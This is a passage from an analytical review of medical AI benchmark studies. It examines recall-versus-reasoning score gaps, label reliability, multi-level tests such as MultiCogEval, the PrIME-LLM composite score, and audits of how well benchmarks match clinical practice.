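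The test conditions may have widened this gap. Yang and colleagues limited each multiple-choice answer to 100 tokens, or well under 100 words, which leaves little room to work through a case. On 115 written case analyses with a limit of 1,000 tokens, experts gave Doubao 93.0% of the available marks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since written answers can earn partial credit, but the high written score suggests that poor reasoning alone doesn't explain the lower exam scores. The published figures for another model, SparkDesk, are also inconsistent. Its scores on the four question types give a weighted mean of 72.5%, but Yang and colleagues report a total of 74.6%.

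Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, compared three recent models with two doctors on 125 questions from China's qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. Overall, the models scored between 84.0% and 85.6%, the chief physician 89.6% and the less experienced attending physician 80.0%. These differences were not statistically significant. The results for three of the five question formats show why the overall scores say so little:

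| Question format | Questions | Chief physician | Attending physician | ChatGPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Case vignettes | 20 | 95.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Linked questions about a developing case | 47 | 93.6% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

On the vignettes, the best model scored 25 points below the chief physician and the other two scored 35 points below. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are good at retrieving knowledge but not yet ready to reason on their own. The linked questions don't fit that conclusion well, because they are described as requiring sustained reasoning while the clinical information changes, and all three models did about as well on them as the chief physician.

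The vignette result also depends on very few answers, since the 25-point lead is five questions and only one chief physician took the test. The paper used McNemar's test for paired data and reports the lead as significant, but the exact version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.06 for a five-question lead. The attending physician scored about 25 points lower on vignettes than on single facts, much as the models did, so the vignettes may simply have been hard for anyone without the chief physician's 15 years of experience.

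### Exams with little or no gap

Other exams show small gaps or none. In *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, Souto, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,041 questions from Brazilian exams for entry to specialist training. A health education researcher who could not see the models' answers used Bloom's taxonomy to sort the questions by whether they required lower-order or higher-order thinking. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the 500 lower-order questions (95% confidence interval 84.3–90.1) and 84.7% on the 541 higher-order ones (81.6–87.7). Neither this difference (p = 0.239) nor GPT-4's 4.1-point difference (p = 0.09) was statistically significant.

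A non-significant result doesn't establish that the gap is zero. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's difference runs from about 2 points better on higher-order questions to about 7 points worse. This range allows for a modest gap but rules out one as large as GPT-4o's 14.5 points in the pooled benchmarks, at least for this exam and these labels. The direction also varied by subject, with GPT-4o scoring about 10 points worse on higher-order questions in internal medicine and 3 points better on them in surgery.

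In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on questions from Italian exams taken at three stages of medical training: 3,301 from the medical school admission test, 6,696 from the licensing exam and 966 from the residency admission test. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three exams (p = 0.32). GPT-4o scored 92.1% on the licensing exam and 96.1% on the residency test, although the residency test is for candidates who already have a medical degree.

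This result shows that more advanced medical content isn't necessarily harder for a model. It is weaker evidence about recall and reasoning, because a test for graduates can be full of isolated facts and a test for school-leavers can contain puzzles. The admission test did contain puzzles, and models did noticeably worse on its logic and mathematics questions than on the rest. Buonocore and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning remains difficult for models. However, all the models date from August 2024 or earlier, and the smallest performed at about the level of guessing.

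### Newer models

Bazoge tested older models on the French exam alongside "reasoning models" from the same companies, so we can check fairly directly whether the gap is shrinking. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On questions with one correct answer, the gap fell from 10.4 points with GPT-4o to 4.1 with the reasoning model o3, and from 7.5 with DeepSeek-V3 to 5.3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across all the models tested, the gap averaged 5.5 points for ordinary models and 2.2 for reasoning models, but these averages include small models that got only about a tenth of the questions right, which leaves little room for a gap.

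The gap seems to have disappeared on neurology questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 16 neurology residents. Neurologists wrote all 107 questions for the study, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them. Two physicians sorted the questions by Bloom's taxonomy.

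| Test-taker | 50 lower-order questions | 57 higher-order questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 66.4% | 63.5% | −2.9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 47.4% | −12.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 68.0% | 68.4% | +0.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.0% | 82.5% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.0% | 82.5% | +10.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 82.0% | 86.0% | +4.0 |

With so few questions, each model's difference is uncertain by roughly 14 to 19 points either way, so no single row is strong evidence. The pattern across models is more convincing. Bard, Claude 1 and the first version of Gemini also did worse on higher-order questions, while none of the three newest models did.

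Souto and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Brazilian study. They gave newer reasoning models the 92 questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had missed. OpenAI's o3 answered 59.6% of the higher-order questions correctly but only 32.5% of the lower-order ones, and o1-preview's results were similar. One plausible reason is that extra reasoning steps help when a model has learned the relevant facts but combined them badly, and help less when it never learned them or the answer key is wrong.

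This trend may not hold generally. On French students' questions that required a short written answer, the average gap was almost as large for reasoning models (7.3 points on a 100-point scale) as for ordinary models (7.8). A language model graded those answers, which adds some uncertainty. The traditional Chinese medicine and prenatal studies tested models in early 2026 and still found lower scores on some kinds of cases.

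A gap in percentage points also shrinks automatically as scores approach 100%. On MedQA, GPT-4o missed 8.9% of recall questions and 13.1% of reasoning questions, a gap of 4.2 points, while o4-mini missed 5.2% and 7.9%, a gap of 2.7 points. Yet both models were about one and a half times as likely to miss a reasoning question as a recall question. On the French exam, this ratio fell from 1.3 for GPT-4o to less than 1.2 for o3, so higher scores alone don't explain the narrower gap there.

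### How far to trust the labels

All these results depend on the labels, and people often disagree about them. Two annotators who labeled 100 questions for Thapa and colleagues disagreed on 18. Studies that use labels from GPT-4o report lower error rates. Reviewers found mistakes in 8.4% of 858 labels for the French questions and in about 4% of 890 labels for *MedXpertQA*. But these reviewers were checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently.

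The MedXpertQA labels matter most because Thapa and colleagues trained their classifier on them. GPT-4o originally assigned these labels with access to experts' answers and explanations. When Thapa and colleagues had GPT-4o label their test questions again, it matched only 62% of the labels, while guessing would match about 50%. Models did no better in the neurology study. Almomani and colleagues compared each model's labels with the physicians' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the highest value was 0.24. For comparison, agreement on 82 of 100 questions split evenly between two types gives a kappa of about 0.64.

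Random labelling mistakes make a gap look smaller, because they put some reasoning questions in the recall group and the reverse. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, then

measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

If 19% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true gap of 8 points shows up as 5 points. The small gap in the Brazilian exam, where one person assigned all the labels, could therefore understate the real one. But random mistakes of this size can't reverse a gap, so they don't explain why newer models did better on higher-order neurology questions.

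The mistakes are probably systematic, because the labels partly correlate with question length. MedXpertQA's reasoning questions average 115 words, and its recall questions average 64. In Thapa and colleagues' test, a simple formula using only word count predicted 72% of the labels, and their classifier predicted 81%. In the French exam, 83% of the single-answer questions labelled as reasoning include a clinical case, compared with 19% of those labelled as understanding.

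Long cases can end in simple questions. The classifier mislabelled one such question, which describes a 47-year-old woman with thirst, obesity, high blood pressure and a page of blood results, then asks for the best screening test for kidney damage. A medical expert labelled it as recall, since anyone who knows the standard urine test can skip most of the case. If many questions like this end up in the reasoning group, a low score there could mean that a model struggles with long texts, and a high score could mean that it has learned to ignore irrelevant details.

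Different labelling methods can even reverse which benchmark appears to require more reasoning. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. It put most of MedQA in the two lowest levels, remembering and understanding, and rated a set of medical questions from MMLU as more demanding. Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled 65.4% of MedQA as reasoning-heavy, but only 11.7% of its MMLU questions. The MMLU selections differ, but both studies used the same 1,273 MedQA questions, so question selection can't explain their disagreement over MedQA.

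The labels seem to reflect a real difference between recall and reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues gave a small model extra training on 7,627 difficult questions their classifier had labelled as reasoning. Its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 47.1% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on recall questions stayed at 60.5%. The same amount of training on difficult recall questions improved neither score. The effect is small, though, and a different training method using the same reasoning questions raised accuracy on recall questions more than on reasoning questions.

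Even if every question were labeled correctly, differences in difficulty would still complicate the comparison. Yang and colleagues point out that questions at higher cognitive levels also tended to be harder in their exam. If reasoning questions are harder for everyone, a model's lower score on them isn't evidence of a weakness specific to AI. The neurology residents also did slightly worse on higher-order questions, and the attending physician did much worse on prenatal vignettes. A fair comparison would use recall and reasoning questions that people find equally hard.

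*MedXpertQA* comes close to this, because it used human answers to select difficult questions of both types. Senior students and trainees scored 45.4% on the text questions labelled as understanding and 41.7% on those labelled as reasoning. GPT-4o scored 29.5% and 30.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 37.4% and 37.9%, so neither did worse on reasoning. OpenAI's o1 did better on reasoning, with 46.2% against 39.7%, although it answered only a tenth of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on reasoning, with 19.9% against 25.8%. *MedXpertQA* also excluded questions that AI models answered easily, which may have affected the two types differently.

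## Tests that compare stages and levels of clinical work

When researchers sort existing exam questions into recall and reasoning, a gap in scores between the two groups is hard to interpret, because the questions can also differ in subject, length and difficulty. Some researchers have instead built tests that deliberately vary the task. One tests the same medical knowledge through three kinds of task, and another follows each patient through several stages of care.

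### The same knowledge at three levels

Zhou and colleagues based their three-level test, MultiCogEval, on Bloom's taxonomy. Its levels follow a doctor's training, from medical school through a clinical internship to residency.

| Level | Task | Source | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary multiple-choice questions | MedQA and MedMCQA | 3,611 |
| Middle | The same questions, reworked | MedQA and MedMCQA | 21,666 |
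| High | Diagnosis with tests that the model has to order | Hospital records | 2,176 |

One of the low-level questions describes a 25-year-old man whose left shoulder has hurt for three years, and asks which of five enzymes he most likely lacks (homogentisic acid oxidase). Zhou and colleagues turned every such question into three new tasks for the middle level. In statement validation, the model decides whether a statement that a particular enzyme is most likely deficient is correct. In multi-step rectification, it reads that "Alice" chose a certain option, decides whether she was right and, if she wasn't, picks the right answer from the rest. In answer existence judgement, it decides whether the correct answer is among the five options.

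Each task comes in two versions with opposite answers, so a model gains nothing by always agreeing. For answer existence, one version keeps the original options and the other swaps the correct enzyme for a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote the statements and the replacement options. Three doctors checked a batch of 100 and found about 5% faulty.

The high level uses admissions to a Boston hospital from MIMIC-IV, a public database. Zhou and colleagues kept 42 diseases that also appear in the exam questions, so that all three levels cover similar topics. The model starts with the history of the patient's present illness. It can then request the physical examination or specific laboratory tests, microbiology tests and scans, and it receives the results before choosing its next step. The model decides when to give a diagnosis.

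Zhou and colleagues call their score for this task full-path accuracy. For each patient, the model earns

(1 if the diagnosis is right, otherwise 0) × (recorded tests that the model ordered / all tests in the record)

A model that makes the right diagnosis after ordering 6 of the 20 tests in a record therefore scores 0.3. The final score is an average that gives each disease equal weight.

The table shows results for five models. Zhou and colleagues corrected the low and middle scores for guessing, and the high level needs no correction because the model has no options to guess from.

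| Model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 65.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 42.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 49.3% | 19.3% |
| o3-mini | 81.3% | 64.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 37.7% | 13.8% |

All five models did worse at each higher level, and their ranking changed. The reasoning model o3-mini was ten points ahead of GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions but four points behind it on hospital cases. Anyone who used exam accuracy to choose between the two for diagnostic work would have picked the model that scored lower on that work.

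### Where the models lost points

Most of the fall from the low to the middle level comes from one of the three reworked tasks, answer existence. GPT-4o scored only 22.4% on it, compared with 66.3% on multi-step rectification and 58.8% on statement validation. Answer existence accounts for about three quarters of GPT-4o's 22-point fall, and the same proportion of DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.3% on the task, which corresponds to about 53% of yes-or-no questions answered correctly before the correction for guessing, little better than chance.

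Zhou and colleagues conclude that models struggle when a problem has more possible answers, as real diagnosis does, but the model still sees only five options in this task. A simpler explanation is that an ordinary question requires only picking the best of the five, while this one also requires judging whether the best is good enough. Doctors need to make that judgement, so the weakness matters. It was smaller in DeepSeek-R1, which got about 73% of these questions right before correction.

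The fall from the middle to the high level depends on the scoring. Zhou and colleagues also report how often some models named the right diagnosis, whatever tests they had ordered:

| Model | Middle level | Right diagnosis | Share of recorded tests ordered | Full-path accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.4% | 53.6% | 30.0% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.0% | 39.6% | 34.4% | 15.8% |
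| Llama3-70B | 39.0% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 18.1% |

GPT-4o named the right diagnosis about as often as it succeeded on the middle level, and DeepSeek-V3 named it considerably more often than it succeeded on that level. For these two models, the second drop in score comes entirely from the deduction for tests they didn't order. The deduction also nearly erases the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-70B, although DeepSeek-V3 got 15 more diagnoses right per hundred.

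Some deduction is defensible, because a correct diagnosis without the examinations that would support it may be luck, and Zhou and colleagues argue that missing a critical finding does more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. However, their formula counts every test in the record, including any that doctors ordered routinely or to monitor treatment. It has no penalty for ordering too many tests, so a model that ordered all of them would lose no points. Zhou and colleagues also instructed the models to order tests "only when necessary for diagnosis", so a model could lose most of its points by following this instruction well.

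Full-path accuracy therefore shows that the models ordered far fewer tests than the hospital did, but not whether they left out the important ones. The models did poorly even on diagnosis alone, since the best of them, DeepSeek-V3, got almost half of the diagnoses wrong.

Some low scores at the high level have little to do with medicine. Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama3-8B, two models with extra medical training, scored 0.3% because they repeated the instructions or wrote irrelevant text. Llama3-Med42-70B, a better medical model, beat the general model it came from by two points on the exam questions but scored about five points lower on the hospital cases (12.4% against 17.8%). Its extra training seems to have improved its exam results without helping it manage a case over several steps.

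### How clinicians did on the same levels

Zhou and colleagues checked their levels by giving four clinicians with three to eight years of experience 20 low-level items, 60 middle-level items and 20 high-level items. The clinicians answered 68.8%, 54.2% and 23.5% correctly, and on average rated the difficulty of the three levels at 5.0, 6.0 and 7.5 out of 10.

Zhou and colleagues present this as validation of the benchmark. It confirms that the levels get harder, which is different from showing that they get more cognitively demanding. The result also weakens the idea that the fall in scores reflects something peculiar to AI. On the high level, GPT-4o's 19.3% is only four points below the clinicians' score.

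The clinicians' scores may have dropped more than the models' between the low level and the reworked middle level. The clinicians' scores appear to be plain percentages of correct answers, while the models' are corrected for guessing. Blind guessing would get 20% of the low-level questions right, since these had five options, and roughly 40% of the middle-level ones. With the same correction, the clinicians scored about 61% on the low level and 24% on the middle level, while GPT-4o scored 78% and 57% on questions from the same source, MedQA. The clinicians' figures are only a rough estimate because they come from four people and 80 questions.

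MultiCogEval has an advantage over sorted exam questions because its low and middle levels use identical cases, so missing knowledge of the subject can't easily explain why a model does worse on the reworked versions. But the reworking changed the format and difficulty as well as the thinking required, and the design doesn't separate their effects. The hospital cases differ from the exam questions in still more ways, including length, number of steps and scoring rule.

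### Following a case from first symptoms to treatment

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) compared stages of care instead of levels of thinking. It tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette reveals a patient's case in steps and asks questions along the way. The questions fall into five domains: differential diagnosis (which conditions could explain the findings so far), diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical questions.

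Many of the questions have several correct answers. In Merck Manuals' vignette *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man*, the reader has to select every listed diagnosis that the history and physical examination cannot exclude. In Merck Manuals' *74 YO Woman with an episode of confusion*, the reader has to select only the "common and/or dangerous" diagnoses that cannot be excluded, which leaves out conditions that are both rare and harmless.

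Each model went through all the vignettes three times, which produced 16,254 responses. Medical students scored the responses against the Manual's answer key, with one student per response. The models could see the earlier conversation and received the next part of the case whether or not they had answered correctly. As Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* points out, a model could therefore reach the later stages after failing the differential diagnosis. In this respect the test is easier than the high level of MultiCogEval, where a model receives only the results it requests.

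Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Rao and colleagues argue that this narrow range hides uneven performance, so they introduced a composite score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM). PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. They name Gemini 1.5 Flash as the weakest model in their abstract but Claude 3.5 Haiku in their results. Accuracy was lowest on differential diagnosis, somewhat higher on diagnostic testing and highest on final diagnosis.

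### What the composite score adds

The composite comes from a radar plot, a chart with one axis for each domain, all starting from the same centre. A model's accuracy in each domain marks a point on that axis, and lines between neighbouring points form a polygon. PrIME-LLM is the area of this polygon divided by the area for a model with perfect scores. For n domains with accuracies r₁ to rₙ, this works out as

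PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁) / n

If a model has the same accuracy a in every domain, each product is a², and so is the composite. Squaring turns accuracies of 0.81 to 0.90 into composites of 0.66 to 0.81, a spread of 15 points. The best and worst published composites are 14 points apart, so uneven performance across domains isn't needed to explain why the composites vary more than the accuracies.

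A wider spread of scores does not by itself make models easier to tell apart. Squaring scores near 0.85 multiplies the differences between them by about 1.7, including differences that arise by chance. Rao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the composite and plain accuracy, so the two put the models in almost the same order.

Marc Succi, a co-author of the study, told TechTarget that an average "can hide a model that performs very badly in one of those domains". That is true, but the composite is not much better at revealing such a model. A model that scores 50% on differential diagnosis and 93.75% in each of the other four domains has an average of 85% and a composite of 0.715. A model that scores 85% in every domain has the same average and a composite of 0.7225, less than 0.01 higher.

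The result also depends on the order of the axes, because the formula multiplies only neighbouring scores. Here are three invented models with the same average:

| | Differential diagnosis | Diagnostic testing | Final diagnosis | Management | Other questions | Average | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.65 |
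| Model C | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

Model B fails half of the questions in two domains and still gets a higher composite than Model A, which scores the same in every domain. Model C is as uneven as Model B but scores five points lower because its weak domains are not adjacent. The composite is least sensitive to weak domains when they are adjacent, and the real models were weakest in differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, which are adjacent in the clinical order that Rao and colleagues use.

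In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, praised the study's design but noted that few researchers have yet validated the index. For someone choosing a model, the five separate accuracies would be more useful than their combined area, and the lowest would show directly which domain is weak.

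### What counts as a failed differential diagnosis

The study's most widely quoted result is its failure rate. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers work, all the models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time". Euronews (2026) repeated the claim in nearly the same words. Rao and colleagues count any answer that is not fully correct as a failure, so a model fails if it leaves out one correct diagnosis or adds one that the answer key excludes, even when it judges all the others correctly.

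Under this rule, a model that judges individual options fairly well still fails many questions. If a question has k options and the model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it judges them all correctly is pᵏ. The table shows the resulting failure rates.

| Options judged correctly | Failure rate with 5 options | Failure rate with 10 options |
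|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 40% |
| 85% | 56% | 80% |
| 75% | 76% | 94% |

If errors were fully independent, a model that is right about 85% of the options would fail 80% of ten-option questions. In practice, a model that misreads a case may get several options wrong at once. This clustering leaves more questions with no errors, so the failure rate would be somewhat lower than in the table.

Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports that the same answers on differential diagnosis were about 75% accurate with partial credit, but more than 80% of them failed without it. Mass General Brigham announced that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, which appears to be a partial-credit figure. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* gives only an upper limit of 40% for the all-or-nothing failure rate on final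 diagnosis. Comparing "90% correct" with "80% failed" therefore probably mixes two scoring rules as well as two clinical tasks.

A gap remains when partial credit counts. Using regression, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. Part of this gap is expected, because a final diagnosis comes after the test results, when the case is clearer for anyone. The question format may also contribute, because when only one diagnosis is correct, choosing it rules out the others, whereas a differential diagnosis requires a separate decision about each option.

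Rao and colleagues think the gap arises because clinicians keep several possibilities open while models settle too early on a single answer. If so, most of the errors should be omissions, but the failure rate does not separate omitted diagnoses from added ones. The distinction also matters for safety, because leaving out a torn aorta is far more dangerous than adding one unlikely condition. Attia mentions another 2026 study, published in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1-preview had its largest advantage over physicians at early triage, when information was scarcest. That result is hard to reconcile with a general weakness at the start of a case.

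Rao and colleagues state that they did not design their test for comparisons with people, and no doctors took it, so nobody knows how often an experienced physician would match the answer key exactly. Two physicians could reasonably disagree about whether an examination has excluded a condition, and at least one of them would then fail.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. In the 2026 study, one person scored each response, although different students usually scored the three runs. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), an earlier study that used vignettes from the same source, two people scored every answer independently and then agreed on a result.

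Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings to test the basic models. They describe the results as a baseline, not the best the models can achieve. The models optimised for reasoning still had higher composite scores, averaging 0.76 against 0.67 for the others. In the regression on plain accuracy, their advantage was about four points. Some of these models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reason at length only when the user turns that setting on, so the comparison may understate what reasoning adds.

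### A 2026 model on four kinds of question

A more recent comparison, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), found no steady decline. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on four datasets, which the researchers arranged from reading research abstracts to diagnosing complex published cases. The study was mainly about Jev, a fast and inexpensive model that assigns probabilities to the options it receives instead of writing text.

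| Dataset | Task | Questions | Options | GPT-6 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Answering a research question from an abstract | 500 | 3 | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| MetaMedQA | US-style exam questions, some without a valid answer | 1,373 | 6 | 82.7% | 74.8% |
| DiagnosisArena | Diagnosing cases from medical journals | 915 | 4 | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| NEJM Case Challenges | Diagnosing difficult hospital cases | 34 | 6 | 82.4% | 61.8% |

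Jev scored much lower on the two sets of diagnostic cases than on the other two sets, while GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was nearly the same on the three sets after PubMedQA. The sets have different numbers of answer options, but GPT-6 Sol's scores still show no decline when corrected for guessing, at about 67%, 79%, 77% and 79%.

The flat result hides a drop in accuracy from ordinary exam questions to the DiagnosisArena cases. MetaMedQA includes 277 questions for which the correct response is "None of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these are about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was correct, which lowered its total to 82.7%. Its accuracy on the DiagnosisArena cases was 12 points lower than on the ordinary questions alone. Jev's accuracy fell by 27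 points on the same comparison, from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Even the 12-point difference does not measure only the extra thinking that complex cases require. DiagnosisArena removed cases that language models solved easily and based its wrong options on mistakes that reasoning models had made, so a lower score than on an unfiltered exam is expected. The NEJM set is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 66.5% to 91.7%.

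The NEJM cases also show that difficulty can affect people and models differently. The journal's readers can vote on the diagnosis, and in the 33 cases with a completed poll, the correct option received an average of 31% of the votes. GPT-6 Sol got 82% of those cases right, although it had only the captions of the images that readers could see. The readers chose to take part and their expertise is unknown, so this is not a comparison with specialists.

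Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also ran GPT-6 Sol with its reasoning switched off. Its accuracy fell by two points on MetaMedQA, three on DiagnosisArena and six on the NEJM cases, a difference of two patients. If earlier models behaved similarly, Rao and colleagues' decision to leave optional reasoning off would explain only a small part of the low scores on differential diagnosis.

GPT-6 Sol had all the relevant findings from the start in every diagnostic case, and the correct diagnosis was always among the options. It did not have to order a test, as models must in MultiCogEval, or decide which of several conditions to keep under consideration, as they must in the MSD vignettes. Providing options can by itself raise accuracy substantially. On DiagnosisArena, OpenAI's older model o1 identified 61.9% of the diagnoses when it could choose from four options, and 31.1% when it had to name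 them itself.

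## What audits find in the benchmark data

Researchers can learn a lot about a benchmark without running a model on it. For example, they can compare its questions with the work clinicians do or check its answer key for mistakes.

*Benchmark Datasets Driving Artificial Intelligence Development Fail to Capture the Needs of Medical Professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 450 datasets for medical language software and compared their tasks with those that clinicians, in an earlier survey, had most wanted to automate. The benchmarks covered few of those tasks and left out routine documentation, which takes up much of clinicians' time.

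### Exam questions and doctors' notes

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with 200 progress notes from a large academic medical centre, half about inpatients and half about outpatients. They kept only the "Assessment and Plan" section of each note, where the doctor interprets the findings and decides what to do. A language model then labelled each note and each MedQA question with its main task, chosen from a list of 15 including diagnosis, treatment or management, side effects and medical ethics.

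MedQA covered a range of real clinical tasks, but it favoured diagnosis over treatment. That emphasis may not match clinical practice, since a patient with diabetes is diagnosed once but needs treatment decisions for decades.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. With 100 notes of each kind, a share near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way. Many progress notes cover several problems, but each note got only one label, and Alaa and colleagues do not report having clinicians check the labels. The choice of notes also favours treatment. Doctors write most progress notes after they have a working diagnosis, and a section containing the plan is bound to discuss treatment. Emergency department notes would probably contain more diagnosis.

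The notes also contained many more medical concepts, such as diseases, drugs and symptoms, than the exam questions, according to a software count. Exam writers include little beyond what the question needs, while a patient's record accumulates details irrelevant to the current decision. Such details can distract language models, so exam scores may be too optimistic, but a count of concepts can't show by how much.

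*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) objects to the emphasis on diagnosis for a different reason. Kaul and Khurshid argue that diagnosis and prognosis are intermediate steps, and that better predictions don't always lead to better treatment. They compare current benchmarks with past clinical trials that measured substances in the blood when they should have measured outcomes such as deaths from heart disease.

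Adding more treatment questions would not fully answer this objection. Their answer keys often reflect expert opinion or a guideline, so a model that gave better advice than the experts would lose points. Kaul and Khurshid want researchers to use the outcomes of real patients instead. But one patient's outcome doesn't show whether another treatment would have worked better, so an answer key based on outcomes would need randomised trials or careful statistical comparisons of many patients.

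### Questions from the public

Some benchmarks consist of questions that the public might ask. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 of these questions from six public benchmarks. The questions include short web searches, long posts on a medical forum, simulated conversations with a chatbot and prompts based on data from fitness trackers.

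Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions and imaging reports in 3.8%. Only 110 questions, or 0.6%, contained text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore very little evidence that a model can explain a patient's own test results.

Rajkomar and colleagues, who all work for Apple, also compared the purpose of the questions with the reasons for visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

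| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Questions about suicidal thoughts were also rare. Of the 73, 62 came from the medical forum and only nine from the newer benchmarks that include chatbot conversations. This is a serious gap, because a person in crisis may well turn to a chatbot.

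The fitness-tracker benchmarks contributed 3,271 prompts from only 857 cases, with three or five prompts per case. None of these prompts counted as containing laboratory results or as being about chronic care, but excluding them makes little difference. Laboratory results would then appear in 6.4% of the questions and chronic care would account for 6.7%, still far below 39%.

The comparison with office visits is a bigger problem, because people may ask a chatbot about different things from those they see a doctor about. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or managing a condition. In the benchmarks, new symptoms and chronic disease together account for about 30% of questions. The categories don't match exactly, and the Copilot figure doesn't separate chronic conditions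 from new symptoms. Still, the analysis suggests that office visits may be the wrong standard for a chatbot.

Only 4.6% of the questions were labeled as being about people over 65, but the true share could be higher because the labels depended on clues in the question. A 70-year-old who didn't mention their age would probably count as an ordinary adult.

### Language models as coders

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled all the prompts except the fitness-tracker ones. To check the labels, Rajkomar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 label nearly 5,000 of the same questions. The two models agreed 90% of the time overall, but only 78.5% on a question's purpose, the label used to calculate the chronic-care figure. Agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, since two language models can make the same mistake.

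Two physicians reviewed the labels on 80 questions and judged 97% of them reasonable. This is reassuring, although they were checking existing labels rather than assigning their own. An error rate of a few per cent could matter for rare categories, such as the 0.6% of questions with text from medical records, but could hardly explain the gap between 5.5% and 39%.

Simpler software can do much worse. A program that searched the fitness-tracker prompts for keywords labelled all 1,750 fitness prompts as involving obesity and respiratory disease, and all 1,521 sleep prompts as involving insomnia. Rajkomar and colleagues noticed the error and discarded those labels.

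### What a mismatch means for the score

Rajkomar and colleagues say only that the benchmarks provide no evidence about whether models perform worse on neglected topics. An audit measures each topic's share in the weighted average, but not how accurate a model is on that topic.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where 5.5% of the questions concern chronic disease, but the share at a clinic is 39%. The model would score about 73% on the clinic's mix if it gets 60% of the chronic-disease questions right, and about 85% if it gets 95% of them right. The audit is the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell from it whether 80% is too high or too low.

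### How few evaluations use patient data

Other audits examine where the test cases come from. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review by Bedi, Liu and colleagues published in *JAMA* in January 2025, found that only about 5% of evaluations used data from real patient care. Kaul and Khurshid cite this review to point out that developers often train medical models on real patient data, but most evaluations rely on invented cases.

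The 5% is much lower than the 40% that Alaa and colleagues found for the use of hospital data in the most cited papers, but the two reviews covered different sets of papers. Alaa and colleagues found 361 open-access papers and examined the 100 most cited, and researchers with access to hospital records may be more likely to write highly cited papers. The 40% is therefore weak evidence that the use of patient data has become common. The main text describes the other 60% as exam-based benchmarks, but the definitions in the appendix include handwritten cases and simulated patients.

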